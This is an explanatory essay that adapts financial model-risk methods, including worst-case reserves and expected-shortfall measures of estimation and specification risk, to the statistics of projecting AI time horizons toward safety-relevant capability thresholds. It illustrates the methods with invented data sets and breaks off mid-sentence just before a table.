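# Separating estimation error from specification error in projections of AI capability: a method from financial model risk

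## What is projected and how a projection can go wrong

A capability projection is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually make one by measuring a series of existing systems, fitting a curve to the measurements and extending it past the last of them. The projection can be wrong for two reasons. Estimation error occurs when the curve has the right shape but its parameters, such as the growth rate, are inaccurate because the data are few and noisy. Specification error occurs when the curve has the wrong shape, such as one with a constant growth rate when the true rate is rising. Banks face both errors when they estimate how much money they could lose, and finance researchers have a method for measuring the two separately.

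People who write about AI use "model" for a trained system such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, while statisticians use it for a formula whose parameters are fitted to data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use the word only in the statistical sense and call the trained systems "AIs". From here on, "model" always means a statistical model, and a trained AI is an "AI system".

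### Why safety decisions need a date

Evaluations describe existing AI systems, but many of the decisions that rest on them concern systems that do not exist yet. Google DeepMind, for instance, organises its safety policy around capability thresholds. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define these as levels of ability at which an AI system may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the policy, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a system reached a threshold. Under that first version, Google DeepMind would pause further development or deployment, or add checks such as more precise tests, if a system reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready.

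How much notice is enough depends on how long the safeguards take to build. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the company had delayed training its next AI system by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to improve alignment and better protect the system's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and a thief could copy them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An error of half a year in a projection is larger than most of these margins.

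AI systems may also become dangerous before they are released. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR, a research non-profit, considered two dangers: AI systems that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI systems that obtain and keep the resources they need to run independently of people. Because either could arise inside a company before the public sees anything, METR concentrated on bounding the risk from further development beyond the system it had tested.

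Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to estimate when they will have an AI system that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their systems has reached so far. Under Measure 1.1 in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to justify it, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". The measure does not specify how to quantify the assumptions or the uncertainties. A developer could therefore comply by giving a narrow range of dates from a single growth curve, without showing how much the range depends on that curve.

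### The time horizon

Projecting ability requires a numerical measure of it. Scores on ordinary tests are awkward for this because they cannot exceed 100%, and a new, harder test has its own scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as a unit that carries over from one set of tasks to the next. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the system completes with 50% probability. METR was still using this measure in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

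The measurement starts with people. METR paid software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security specialists to attempt most of its tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it had no usable human times, it relied on expert estimates. The AI system then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues turned graded scores into a yes or no with a cut-off that stood for human performance. They then fitted this model to the results:

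success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the term in brackets is zero, and since σ(0) = 1/2, the system has a 50% chance of success.

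In an invented example, h is 60 minutes, β is 0.7 and the logarithms are base 2, so each unit is one doubling of task length. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the formula gives a success rate of σ(1.4), about 80%. For a four-hour task, two doublings longer than the horizon, it gives σ(−1.4), about 20%. The same fit yields a horizon for any success rate, and this system's 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon at success rate q, without assuming a particular formula, as the task length at which the success curve has fallen to q. Their definition requires only that success always falls as tasks get longer.

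METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI system works on them. The system may need much less than two hours, or may fail however long it runs. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and security, and they come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest.

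### From horizons to a crossing date

To find the trend in horizons across successive leading AI systems, Kwa and colleagues fitted a second model, a straight line relating the logarithm of a system's horizon to its release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, the time the horizon takes to double. If the line rises by b doublings a year, the doubling time is 1/b years. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The two models are therefore separate, and either can introduce error.

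The crossing date is the date on which the projected line reaches a capability threshold. Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one working month, which they set at 167 hours, partly because a new employee needs roughly that long to begin to be useful. For a system that now has horizon h₀, and a threshold H, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(H/h₀).

Going from one hour to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, so a one-month error in the doubling time moves the crossing date by more than seven months. Errors in the starting point have less effect. If the true horizon today is twice the measured one, the crossing comes one doubling time earlier.

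### Five points and two curves

A small invented data set shows how the two errors differ. Five AI systems come out a year apart, with horizons of about 2.1, 4.3, 7, 13 and 39 minutes, or 1.1, 2.1, 2.8, 3.7 and 5.3 doublings above one minute. Assume each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings. One analyst fits a straight line to the doublings, which means a constant doubling time. Another adds a squared term, so growth can speed up or slow down. The table gives both fits with their 95% bands, where x is the year.

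| Fit | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Reaches 10 doublings (about 17 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line: x | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 8.0 ± 0.6 | Year 10.0 |
| Curve: 0.7 + 0.4x + 0.1x² | 2.8 ± 0.3 | 5.2 ± 0.4 | 10.3 ± 2.5 | Year 7.8 |

Over the range of the data, the two fits are nearly the same. The line is within 0.3 doublings of every point and the curve is within 0.2, which is about what noise of that size would produce. By year 8 they differ by 2.3 doublings, with horizons of just over four hours and 21 hours, and their crossing dates are more than two years apart.

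The ± figures in each row are estimation error. They assume the shape of the fit is correct and reflect only how far its parameters could be off. The line's band for year 8 runs from 7.4 to 8.6, well below the curve's 10.3, so an analyst who had only the line would report a fairly precise answer with no sign that a slightly different formula gives a different one. The gap between the rows comes from the choice of shape. If growth follows the curve, the line's specification error in year 8 is 2.3 doublings, almost four times the half-width of its band.

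A more flexible shape lowers the risk of specification error but increases estimation error. The curve has a third parameter to estimate from the same five points, and its band in year 8 is about four times as wide as the line's. The 95% range for its squared term just includes zero, which would make the curve a straight line.

More data help more with estimation error than with specification error. A hundred times as many measurements in the same five years would shrink the line's band in year 8 to a tenth of its width. The band would still be centered around 8, so if the truth is 10.3, the analyst would only be more confident in a wrong number. With that many measurements, a statistical test would detect the bend, and the analyst would drop the line. But other shapes could match the curve through year 5 and diverge from it afterwards, and no number of measurements from the first five years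 would settle which one to use. METR gives an example when it explains why it does not fit S-shaped curves, which level off at a ceiling. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in early data can lead to very different fitted ceilings.

The bands in the example come from a textbook formula that requires simple assumptions about noise. Evaluators mostly use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new data set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, refit the model, and do this thousands of times to see how much the answer varies. Kwa and colleagues drew families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual attempts, 10,000 times over. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of the refits fall below, and METR asks readers to read its error bars this way.

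The other common tool is the posterior distribution. An analyst assigns a probability to each plausible parameter value, then raises or lowers those probabilities according to how well each value accounts for the data. The updated probabilities form the posterior. Nguyen and Fithian estimate each task's difficulty as the average of a posterior that combines the results of every AI system that tried the task with the difficulty expected from how long the task takes humans.

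Both methods assume that the model's form is correct. An analyst who bootstraps the straight line gets 10,000 straight lines. To detect specification error, the analyst also has to fit other forms and compare the results.

Even a curve with the right shape for the past is useful for projection only if the future resembles the past. A process is stationary when its statistical properties do not change over time, as with repeated throws of the same die. The level of a growing time horizon is not stationary, so a straight-line projection requires a stationary growth rate, one that keeps varying around the same average. A structural break is a date at which the process itself changes, and data from before the break may be of little use for predicting what comes after it.

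### Counting the worst cases

A band of ± 0.6 gives equal weight to errors in either direction, but for safety it is worse if a dangerous ability arrives sooner than projected, because there may be no safeguards. If it arrives later, the developer has built its safeguards early. Risk managers in finance similarly worry far more about large losses than about large gains, and they have two standard ways to summarise the bad end of a distribution.

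Take 100 equally likely scenarios, again invented, and let the loss in each be the number of months by which the safeguards come too late. In 95 of them the loss is 12 months or less, with 12 the largest of these. In the other five it is 13, 14, 16, 20 and 27 months. Value at risk at the 5% level is the loss that only the worst 5% of cases exceed, here 12 months. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss within that worst 5%, here 18 months. (Some authors label the same level 95%, counting from the other end.)

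If the worst case changes from 27 months to 57, value at risk is still 12 months, because it depends only on where the worst five cases begin. Expected shortfall rises to 24 months. Expected shortfall is therefore more informative about how bad the worst cases are, but it is also harder to estimate, because it depends on a few extreme scenarios that the data may barely constrain.

It also depends heavily on the choice of curve. In the five-point example, the bad outcomes for year 8 are the high ones, where ability has grown most. If the uncertainty around each fit is normally distributed, the worst 5% of outcomes average 8.7 doublings under the line and 12.9 under the curve, or horizons of roughly seven hours and 130 hours. These horizons differ by a factor of nearly twenty, compared with about five for the central projections.

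## How finance separates estimation error from specification error

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset, such as a share index, at a fixed price on a later date. Its value depends on how far the asset might move before then, so traders calculate it with a model based mainly on volatility, the typical size of the asset's movements. Kerkhof (2003), in *Model risk analysis for risk management and option pricing*, describes a seller who assumes too low a volatility, and so charges too little for the option and misjudges how much of the asset to hold as protection. A seller who assumes too high a volatility may not find a buyer. These are estimation errors if the asset moves as the model assumes. If it does not, for instance because large moves are more common than the model allows, the model has a specification error, and Kerkhof thinks the damage may be worse.

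Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced an $83 million loss in March 1997 because its own pricing model had overvalued a portfolio of interest-rate contracts (Cont 2006, *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments*). Finance writers call the danger of such losses "model risk." They call the part that comes from estimation error "estimation risk," and the part that comes from specification error "specification risk" or "misspecification risk."

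### A reserve for the worst plausible model

Kerkhof, Melenberg and Schumacher (2002), in *Model Risk and Regulatory Capital*, proposed that banks hold more capital in markets that are harder to model. Most large banks already kept some reserve for this, which meant waiting to book profits that depended heavily on the model. The paper supplied a rule for how large the reserve should be. The bank first calculates the risk of its portfolio, as value at risk or expected shortfall, under the model it normally uses (the "nominal" model). It then draws up a set of other models that could plausibly be true, calculates the same risk under each, and takes the highest figure:

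model reserve = highest risk in the set − risk under the nominal model

To split the reserve, the bank needs two sets. The narrow set contains only models of the same form as the nominal one, with every parameter value inside a confidence region, usually 95%. The wide set also contains models of other forms that are compatible with the data. Then

estimation risk = highest risk in the narrow set − risk under the nominal model

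misspecification risk = highest risk in the wide set − highest risk in the narrow set

Suppose the usual model gives an expected shortfall of $10 million. Varying the parameters within their margins of error raises it to at most $12 million, and allowing other shapes raises it to at most $17 million. The bank then reserves $2 million for estimation risk and $5 million for misspecification risk, or $7 million in total. The misspecification reserve could be negative if the wide set left out anything in the narrow set, so Kerkhof and colleagues enlarge the wide set to include all of it.

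They tried this on 20 years of daily returns from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ending in October 2001. The nominal model assumed that returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For the wide set, they dropped this assumption and used the observed returns, with a margin for sampling error. Losses should exceed a correct 1% value-at-risk limit on about 1% of days.

| How the limit was set | Days over the 2.5% limit | Days over the 1% limit |
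|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, best estimate | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Bell curve, worst plausible parameters | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| No assumed curve, worst plausible case | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Allowing for estimation error was enough at the 2.5% level but not at the 1% level, where losses still exceeded the limit on 1.7% of days, too many to attribute to chance. Large daily moves are more common than the bell curve implies, and changing the curve's parameters within their margins of error did not correct for that. Only the limit that also allowed for a differently shaped distribution was adequate at both levels.

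In a second experiment, Kerkhof and colleagues considered a bank that sells $100 worth of options at a time and hedges by trading the underlying asset once a day. The bank uses the Black-Scholes model, which assumes constant volatility and normally distributed returns. For one-year contracts on the S&P 500 between 1988 and 2001, total risk was $89.60, measured as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases plus a margin for sampling error. The model itself predicted $44.10 of this, because trading once a day gives imperfect protection. Estimation risk added $13.90 and misspecification risk $31.60.

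Starting the sample in 1981 brought in the stock market crash of October 1987, which raised the misspecification part roughly eightfold, to about $258. If the bank had measured its specification error before the crash, it would have had little reason to expect such a large figure.

Estimation risk was sometimes larger than misspecification risk. For three-month contracts in the later sample, with value at risk at the 1% level, estimation risk was 34% of the total and misspecification risk was zero. The zero does not prove that the model was right, because misspecification risk is only what the wide set adds to the narrow one. If the parameters are uncertain enough, the narrow set may already reach the highest loss.

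The experiment also shows how easily an analyst can understate estimation risk. The bank sells a new one-year option every day, so two options sold a day apart cover nearly the same year, and the sample contains much less information than the number of data points suggests. If an analyst treats the results as independent, the standard error of value at risk at the 5% level for the full sample appears to be $4.20. Correcting for the overlap raises the standard error to $47.20 and the upper limit of the estimate from $94.60 to $178.90.

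Regulators at the time dealt with model risk indirectly, through a multiplier. A bank had to hold capital of at least three times its average value at risk over the previous 60 days, and up to four times if its model had performed badly (Barrieu and Scandolo, 2013, *Assessing Financial Model Risk*). In the 2002 paper, a factor of 2 for the S&P 500 and 1.6 for the pound-dollar exchange rate comfortably covered model risk at the 1% level. In the published journal version, *Model risk and capital reserves* (Kerkhof, Melenberg and Schumacher, 2010), estimation and misspecification risk together accounted for about half of the official multipliers.

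The journal article also discusses a third source, identification risk. In econometrics, data fail to identify a quantity when models that fit the data equally well give different values for it. Suppose a currency has had a fixed exchange rate for 20 years. A model with no chance of a devaluation and a model with a small chance of a large one may fit that record about equally well, but they imply very different losses. Neither more precise parameter estimates nor a test of fit would help a bank choose between them. To cover the risk of a devaluation, the bank has to include the second model in its set for reasons other than fit and reserve for the losses it implies. Another version of the working paper, *Model risk and regulatory capital*, suggests that identification risk, further misspecification and possibly other factors account for the remaining half of the multipliers.

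### Expected shortfall inside a single model

The worst-case reserve is sensitive to the boundary of the 95% confidence region, because a parameter value just inside it can determine the whole reserve, while one just outside has no effect. *Measures of Model Risk in Continuous-time Finance Models* (Emese Lazar, Shuyuan Qi and Radu Tunaru, 2020) instead weights every parameter value by its posterior probability and summarises the result with expected shortfall.

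Their calculation starts with one model, one option and a record of past prices. Write θ for the model's parameters, such as the average volatility or the frequency of sudden jumps. The posterior distribution of θ follows from Bayes' rule:

posterior probability of θ ∝ probability of the data given θ × prior probability of θ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each value of θ implies a price for the option,

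price(θ) = e^(−rT) × average payoff under θ

where T is the time until the option expires, r is the interest rate, and the first factor converts a future payment into today's money. The average uses probabilities adjusted for the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. Because θ is uncertain, so is the price. The researchers drew many values of θ from the posterior by computer simulation and priced the option with each, which gave them a posterior distribution of the price.

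Three numbers summarise this distribution. Let m be its mean, L the average of its lowest 5%, and R the average of its highest 5%. A buyer who pays m loses if the option is really worth less, so the low end matters. A seller who charges m loses if it is worth more, so the high end matters. Estimation risk is the expected shortfall of the distribution around its own mean:

buyer's estimation risk = m − L

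seller's estimation risk = R − m

The market price of the option does not appear in these formulas. It comes in with total risk, which is the expected shortfall of the same distribution around the market price, P. For the buyer,

total risk = P − L

specification risk = total risk − estimation risk

The seller's version uses R in the same way. In an invented example, the model's mean price is $10, the lowest 5% of prices average $9 (L), the highest 5% average $11.20 (R), and the market price is $12. The buyer's estimation risk is $10 − $9 = $1 and total risk is $12 − $9 = $3, which leaves $2 of specification risk. L cancels in the subtraction, so specification risk is the gap between the market price and the model's mean price.

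Expected shortfall has another advantage over value at risk besides its attention to the worst cases. As Kerkhof and colleagues explain, splitting a risk into parts can make it disappear from value at risk. Take two unrelated loans of $100, each with a 4% chance of total loss. Value at risk at the 5% level is zero for each loan, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. But the chance that at least one loan fails is 7.8%, so value at risk for the pair is $100. Expected shortfall is $80 for each loan and about $103 for the pair. Adding the separate expected shortfalls therefore gives a cautious estimate of the combined risk, which is what a supervisor wants.

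### Simple and flexible models on the same options

The 2020 paper applied this measure to two families of models that allow jumps (sudden large moves) and examined how well they captured stock and option prices together. Both risks are in the same units, so an analyst can add them and see whether a more flexible model is worth its extra estimation error.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an option's market price is $10. A simple model gives a mean price of $8, and its lowest 5% of prices average $7.60. A flexible model gives a mean of $9.60, and its lowest 5% average $8. For a buyer, the simple model has 40 cents of estimation risk and $2 of specification risk, while the flexible model has $1.60 of estimation risk and 40 cents of specification risk.

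The two risks add up to $2.40 for the simple model and $2 for the flexible one. The flexible model is therefore the better choice here, although its extra estimation risk offsets three-quarters of the reduction in specification risk. Anyone who looked only at estimation risk would choose the simple model, because its range of prices is narrow, but that range is in the wrong place.

The method calculates expected shortfall separately for each model and then compares the results. It does not pool the models' price distributions or assign probabilities to the models, so none of its expected shortfall figures accounts for uncertainty about which model is right. Specification risk can be measured here because the option has a market price, which serves as the correct answer for every model.

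The definitions changed before the work reached a journal. Lazar, Qi and Tunaru (2024), in *Measures of Model Risk for Continuous-Time Finance Models*, treat specification risk as the part of a pricing error that estimation error cannot explain. If the market price lies between the two tail averages, L and R, specification risk is zero. If it lies outside them, specification risk is the distance to the nearer one:

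buyer's specification risk = L − P if P is below L, and otherwise zero

seller's specification risk = P − R if P is above R, and otherwise zero

Total risk is now the sum of estimation and specification risk, where before it was the starting point of the subtraction. To describe a model without regard to who is trading, the journal version takes the larger of the buyer's and the seller's figures. With the invented option from before, whose tail averages are $9 and $11.20, the two definitions give these amounts of specification risk:

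| Market price | 2020 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $12 | $2.00 | $0.80 |

At a market price of $11, the model's mean price is a dollar too low. The 2020 definition counts that dollar as specification risk, while the 2024 definition excludes it because uncertain parameters could produce a gap that large. Neither definition is wrong, but figures calculated under different definitions are not comparable.

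The journal version tested six models on data for the S&P 500 and its options. One of its two estimation methods used daily prices from 1996 to 2017 for options 30 days from expiry that give the right to sell at a fixed price (put options). Under this method, roughly 80% of one day's pricing error carried over to the next, so a long run of daily prices provides less evidence than it would if the errors were independent.

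Five of the models had stochastic volatility, which varies randomly over time, and differed in how they handled jumps. In the sixth, three random factors drove the market, and the frequency of jumps changed with conditions. This three-factor model had the lowest total risk. A larger model can also have higher total risk, since extra parameters can increase estimation risk by more than they reduce specification risk.

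The method treats buyers and sellers separately, and Lazar and colleagues found that sellers tended to face more estimation risk. The difference between the two sides' model risk was also associated with a wider gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold options. This is some evidence that the measure captures a cost that dealers care about, although other factors also widen that gap.

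### Worst cases, ranges and averages

If no single model is clearly right, an analyst could give each one a probability and average over them. Cont describes the standard way of doing this, Bayesian model averaging, which applies Bayes' rule to whole models:

posterior probability of a model ∝ probability of the data under that model × its prior probability

The averaged price is the sum of the models' prices, each weighted by its model's posterior probability. Cont accepts that averaging makes estimates more stable and improves predictions, but doubts that it suits risk management. Averaging requires a prior probability for each model, but few people have a considered view on how much more likely stochastic volatility is than constant volatility with jumps, and they have little experience to guide them. It also takes a lot of computation when the models are complicated. And a risk manager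 mainly wants to know how far a price could be wrong, which an average does not show.

Cont prefers a worst-case approach. The analyst collects models that reproduce the market prices of common, heavily traded options, and uses them all to price a less common one. The gap between the highest and lowest prices measures the uncertainty about the model. The analyst doesn't have to assign each model a probability, only decide whether to include it. The drawback is that a barely credible model counts as much as a well-supported one if it gives the most extreme price. Cont notes that the worst-case rule corresponds to an infinite aversion to model uncertainty.

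Barrieu and Scandolo made the worst-case measure easier to compare between portfolios. Kerkhof and colleagues' reserve is an amount of money, so it is bigger for a bigger portfolio even when the model is equally good. Barrieu and Scandolo's absolute measure divides the reserve by the risk under the reference model. Their relative measure divides it by the distance between the highest and lowest risk in the set:

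absolute measure = (highest − reference) / reference

relative measure = (highest − reference) / (highest − lowest)

For example, suppose the reference model gives a risk of $10 million, and the models in the set range from $8 million to $15 million. The reserve is $5 million, the absolute measure is 0.5 and the relative measure is about 0.71. Adding an optimistic model with a risk of $5 million leaves the reserve and the absolute measure unchanged but lowers the relative measure to 0.5. The relative measure shows how conservative the reference model's estimate is compared with those of the other models. It is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong choice of model could do, because adding optimistic models lowers it without reducing that harm.

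The size of the worst case depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. Barrieu and Scandolo illustrate this with Stahl's 1997 justification for the regulators' multiplier of three to four. Suppose a bank knows only that its profits and losses average zero and have standard deviation σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a loss of at least q standard deviations is at most 1/q², whatever the shape of the distribution. Value at risk at the 1% level is therefore at most 10σ, since 1/10² is 1%. Under a normal distribution it is 2.33σ, so the worst case is about 4.3 times as large. At the 5% level the ratio is about 2.7.

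Stahl's bound allows every distribution with the right mean and standard deviation, including shapes that nobody would propose for a real market. Kerkhof and colleagues allowed only distributions compatible with the observed returns, and for the S&P 500 a factor of 2 was enough. Their factor differs from Stahl's 4.3 largely because the two approaches allow different distributions.

Other researchers measure how much models disagree without singling out the worst one. Fritzsch, Timphus and Weiß (2021), in *Marginals Versus Copulas*, discarded any model whose past risk forecasts had failed a statistical test, then calculated the average distance of the remaining forecasts from their mean. For a $100,000 portfolio over ten days, this average distance reached $2,264 for forecasts of expected shortfall. Nearly all of the disagreement came from the choice of formula for how assets move together,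 rather than the choice of formula for each asset on its own. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017), in *Model risk of risk models*, found that disagreement among models was usually negligible in calm markets but rose sharply in distressed ones.

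## What the expected-shortfall measure counts as specification error

Disagreement among models shows that some of them must be wrong, but not which. The expected-shortfall measure assigns each model its own specification risk by comparing its prices with the market price. The result depends on both how far off the model is and how uncertain its parameters are. The dependence on parameter uncertainty causes trouble when data are scarce.

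### Errors within a model's range

In the journal version, Lazar and colleagues measure specification risk as the distance by which the market price, P, falls outside the model's range, which runs from the lower tail average, L, to the upper tail average, R. L is below the 5% point of the price distribution and R is above the 95% point, so specification risk is zero whenever P lies between the 5% and 95% points.

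The 2020 definition seems to give a different answer, because for a buyer it counts the whole gap between the market price and the model's mean price. However, Lazar and Qi (2022), in *Model Risk in the Over-the-Counter Market*, kept the 2020 subtraction but averaged the buyer's and seller's figures, which gives nearly the same answer as the journal version. The derivation below uses their formulas but is not theirs.

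Let l and r be matching points in the two tails of the model's price distribution, such as the 2% and 98% points, and let m be its mean. Lazar and Qi treat every distance as positive. Averaged over buyer and seller, the pair contributes

estimation risk = ½(m − l) + ½(r − m) = ½(r − l)

total risk = ½|P − l| + ½|r − P|

If P is anywhere between l and r, total risk is also ½(r − l), so the difference is zero. If P is above r, the difference is P − r.

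The full measure averages over all such pairs, from the 5% and 95% points outwards. A price between the 5% and 95% points is inside every pair, so specification risk is zero. If the price is above the whole distribution, it is outside every pair, and the average of P − r is P − R. The two versions differ only for prices within the tails, where the averaged version gives a slightly higher figure.

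Suppose a model's prices are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the market price is 112. The highest 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so R is 120.6. Estimation risk is 20.6 and specification risk is zero. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, R falls to 106.2, estimation risk falls to 6.2, and specification risk rises to 5.8. The model's mean price is 12 too low in both cases, but the measure attributes none of that error to the model's form in the first case.

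Lazar and colleagues define it this way because, they argue, a model should have no specification risk if the true process is a special case of it, however poorly its parameters are known. In that case, the market price would usually fall inside the range. But it would also fall inside if the model were wrong and its parameters were so uncertain that the range covered the price anyway. Zero specification risk therefore means only that the data have not ruled the model out, as with a non-significant result in a statistical test.

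When Lazar and colleagues forecast option prices a year ahead, two of their models had average errors of 8.2 and 8.3, in the same units as the prices. For the first model, in which price and volatility jump together, the measure counted 5.3 of the error as estimation error and 2.9 as specification error. For the second, which has a different kind of jump, estimation error was 2.9 and specification error was 5.4. An analyst who compared only the specification errors would think the second model nearly twice as bad as the first, although their average errors were almost equal.

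### Few data, wide ranges

A small sample leaves the parameters uncertain, which widens the range. It is also weak evidence about whether the model has the right form. The specification risk given by the measure therefore tends to be low when analysts know least about the form.

Lazar and colleagues encountered the first half of this problem when they found that one year of daily index returns could produce very large estimation risk, so they used five years. With one year, the wider ranges would probably have included more of the market prices, and specification risk would have fallen without any change to the models. They also note that a more general model, with more parameters to estimate, typically has higher estimation risk and lower specification risk. Part of the reduction in specification risk can come from the wider range alone.

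When a projection's uncertainty range is wide, the measure can count even a large miss as no specification error. In the five-point example of growing time horizons, the fit with a squared term projected 10.3 doublings above one minute for year 8. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, its tail averages are about 7.7 and 12.9 doublings, or horizons of roughly three and a half hours and 130 hours. The measure would assign the curve zero specification risk for any outcome between those two.

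The straight line, fitted to the same points, has a range of only 7.3 to 8.7 doublings. If the outcome is 10.3, the line is 2.3 doublings too low, and the measure counts 0.7 of this as estimation error and 1.6 as specification error. If the outcome is 12.5, the curve's projection is too low by almost as much, 2.2 doublings, but the measure counts all of it as estimation error.

The line is also a special case of the curve, with the squared term fixed at zero. An analyst who starts with the curve will regard a wrong squared term as estimation error, while one who starts with the line will regard the missing term as specification error. Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016), in *Model uncertainty in risk capital measurement*, call the distinction arbitrary in such cases and give the example of a bank that uses a normal distribution when losses follow a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. The bank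 has chosen the wrong family of distributions, but because the normal is a limiting case of the t-distribution, one could equally say that it chose the right family and the wrong value for the parameter that controls the tails.

### An outcome to compare with

To calculate specification risk on a given date, an analyst also needs a value for P on that date. Heavily traded options have a market price every day, but nobody can observe the time horizon of an AI system that does not exist yet. An evaluator can therefore calculate the estimation risk of a projection but not its specification risk.

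Lazar and Qi had a similar difficulty with over-the-counter contracts, which dealers trade privately. They thought supply and demand affected dealers' quotes too much for the quotes to serve as fair prices, so they used payoffs instead. For each day, they compared the model's current price distribution with the actual payoffs of identical contracts that had expired over the previous 21 trading days.

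An evaluator can do something comparable by fitting the curve to AI systems released before some date, projecting it forward, and comparing the projection with the systems that came later. Evaluators can check METR's six-month upper bound on time horizons this way. This is the only available substitute for a market price that uses real outcomes.

The one-year forecasts by Lazar and colleagues came from a test of this kind. Each January they used their estimated parameters to forecast option prices one month and one year ahead. The forecasting error they attributed to estimation was only 3% to 7% larger at one year than at one month. The error they attributed to specification doubled or tripled for four of the five models. For the fifth, which had by far the most specification error at one month, it rose by about a sixth.

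This suggests that a model can look well specified over a month and still be poor over a year, so an evaluator who tests a growth curve over six months should not assume that the result holds for two years. The specification part also grows for reasons other than wrong formulas, because Lazar and colleagues assign to it whatever estimation risk does not cover. That would include the effect of a shock that no model could have predicted.

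Chance can inflate the measured specification risk even over short periods. Ignoring interest and any compensation for risk, an option that pays $20 or nothing with equal probability has a correct price of $10. A model that gives exactly $10, with no uncertainty, has neither estimation error nor specification error. But every payoff differs from the model's price by $10, so a comparison with payoffs gives a specification risk of $10.

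Lazar and Qi measured specification risk for the same one-month option against both market prices and payoffs. Depending on the model, the risk was 2.3 to 6.5 times as high against payoffs. They interpret the difference as the extra risk borne by investors who hold an option until it expires, but some of it must be chance variation in individual payoffs. The same models were best and worst under both methods.

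The measured horizon of a single AI system is also partly random, as some systems fall above the trend and others below it. An evaluator should therefore compare it with a range that covers both the scatter of individual systems and uncertainty about the curve. Otherwise ordinary scatter will count as specification error. Holding out data leaves fewer systems to fit, which widens the range and makes a finding of zero specification risk more likely.

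An evaluator can calculate the spread between rival curves for any future date, because the calculation doesn't require the actual outcome. Lazar and Qi call this spread model selection risk and define one version for buyers and another for sellers. The seller's version is the difference between the highest and lowest values of R among the models, and the buyer's version is the same difference for L. In the five-point example, the line and the curve differ in year 8 by 4.2 doublings at the high end and by less than half a doubling at the low end. The choice between them therefore mainly affects the estimate of how fast growth might be, which matters more for safety than how slow it might be.

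A narrow spread between models' estimates is weak evidence that the models are right. Lazar and Qi also studied variance swaps, contracts whose payoff depends on how much the market fluctuates over the following month. During the financial crisis, from September 2008 to April 2009, the average estimates of four models with random volatility differed by at most 33, on a scale where the fluctuation implied by option prices averaged 212. Each model had a specification risk of more than 140 when measured against the fluctuations that actually occurred.

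The spread, like any worst-case measure, depends on which models are compared. For another type of contract, removing one model from the comparison cut the buyer's spread from 6.4 to 3.1 but the seller's only from 3.5 to 3.3.

Expert forecasts are the third possible stand-in for P. Experts may know things that past measurements cannot contain, such as a planned increase in computing power or a new training method, so a large gap between their forecast and the curve is a reason to look for something the curve leaves out. But the evaluator cannot tell from the gap whether the forecast or the curve is wrong. Like the dealers' quotes that Lazar and Qi rejected, a forecast is someone's opinion of the value, not the value itself. Experts may also have made their forecast by extending the same trend, in which case their agreement with the curve adds almost no information. If the experts disagree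 with each other, the evaluator has several values of P, each giving a different specification risk.

An evaluator who has to choose should start with held-out data, because an actual outcome can contradict both the curve and the experts. The spread and the forecasts are more useful for dates too far ahead to test against past data, as warnings that a projection depends on its curve. Neither yields specification risk as Lazar and colleagues meant it.

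### Would more data help?

A defender of the measure could reply that evaluators only need it to guide their next step. They would collect more data if estimation risk is large and look for a better curve if specification risk is large.

Some evidence suggests that the two labels carry different information. Lazar and colleagues regressed the size of each pricing error on the two risks. An extra unit of specification risk went with an extra 1.1 to 1.5 units of pricing error, depending on the model, while an extra unit of estimation risk went with only about 0.4. But part of this difference comes from the definitions. Specification risk is above zero only when the error is too large for estimation risk to cover, so it necessarily goes with large errors.

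The earlier example, with a mean of 100 and a correct answer of 112, allows a more direct test. Suppose the model has the wrong form, so that its mean stays at 100 however much data the analyst collects, while its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Under the journal definition, the two risks then change like this:

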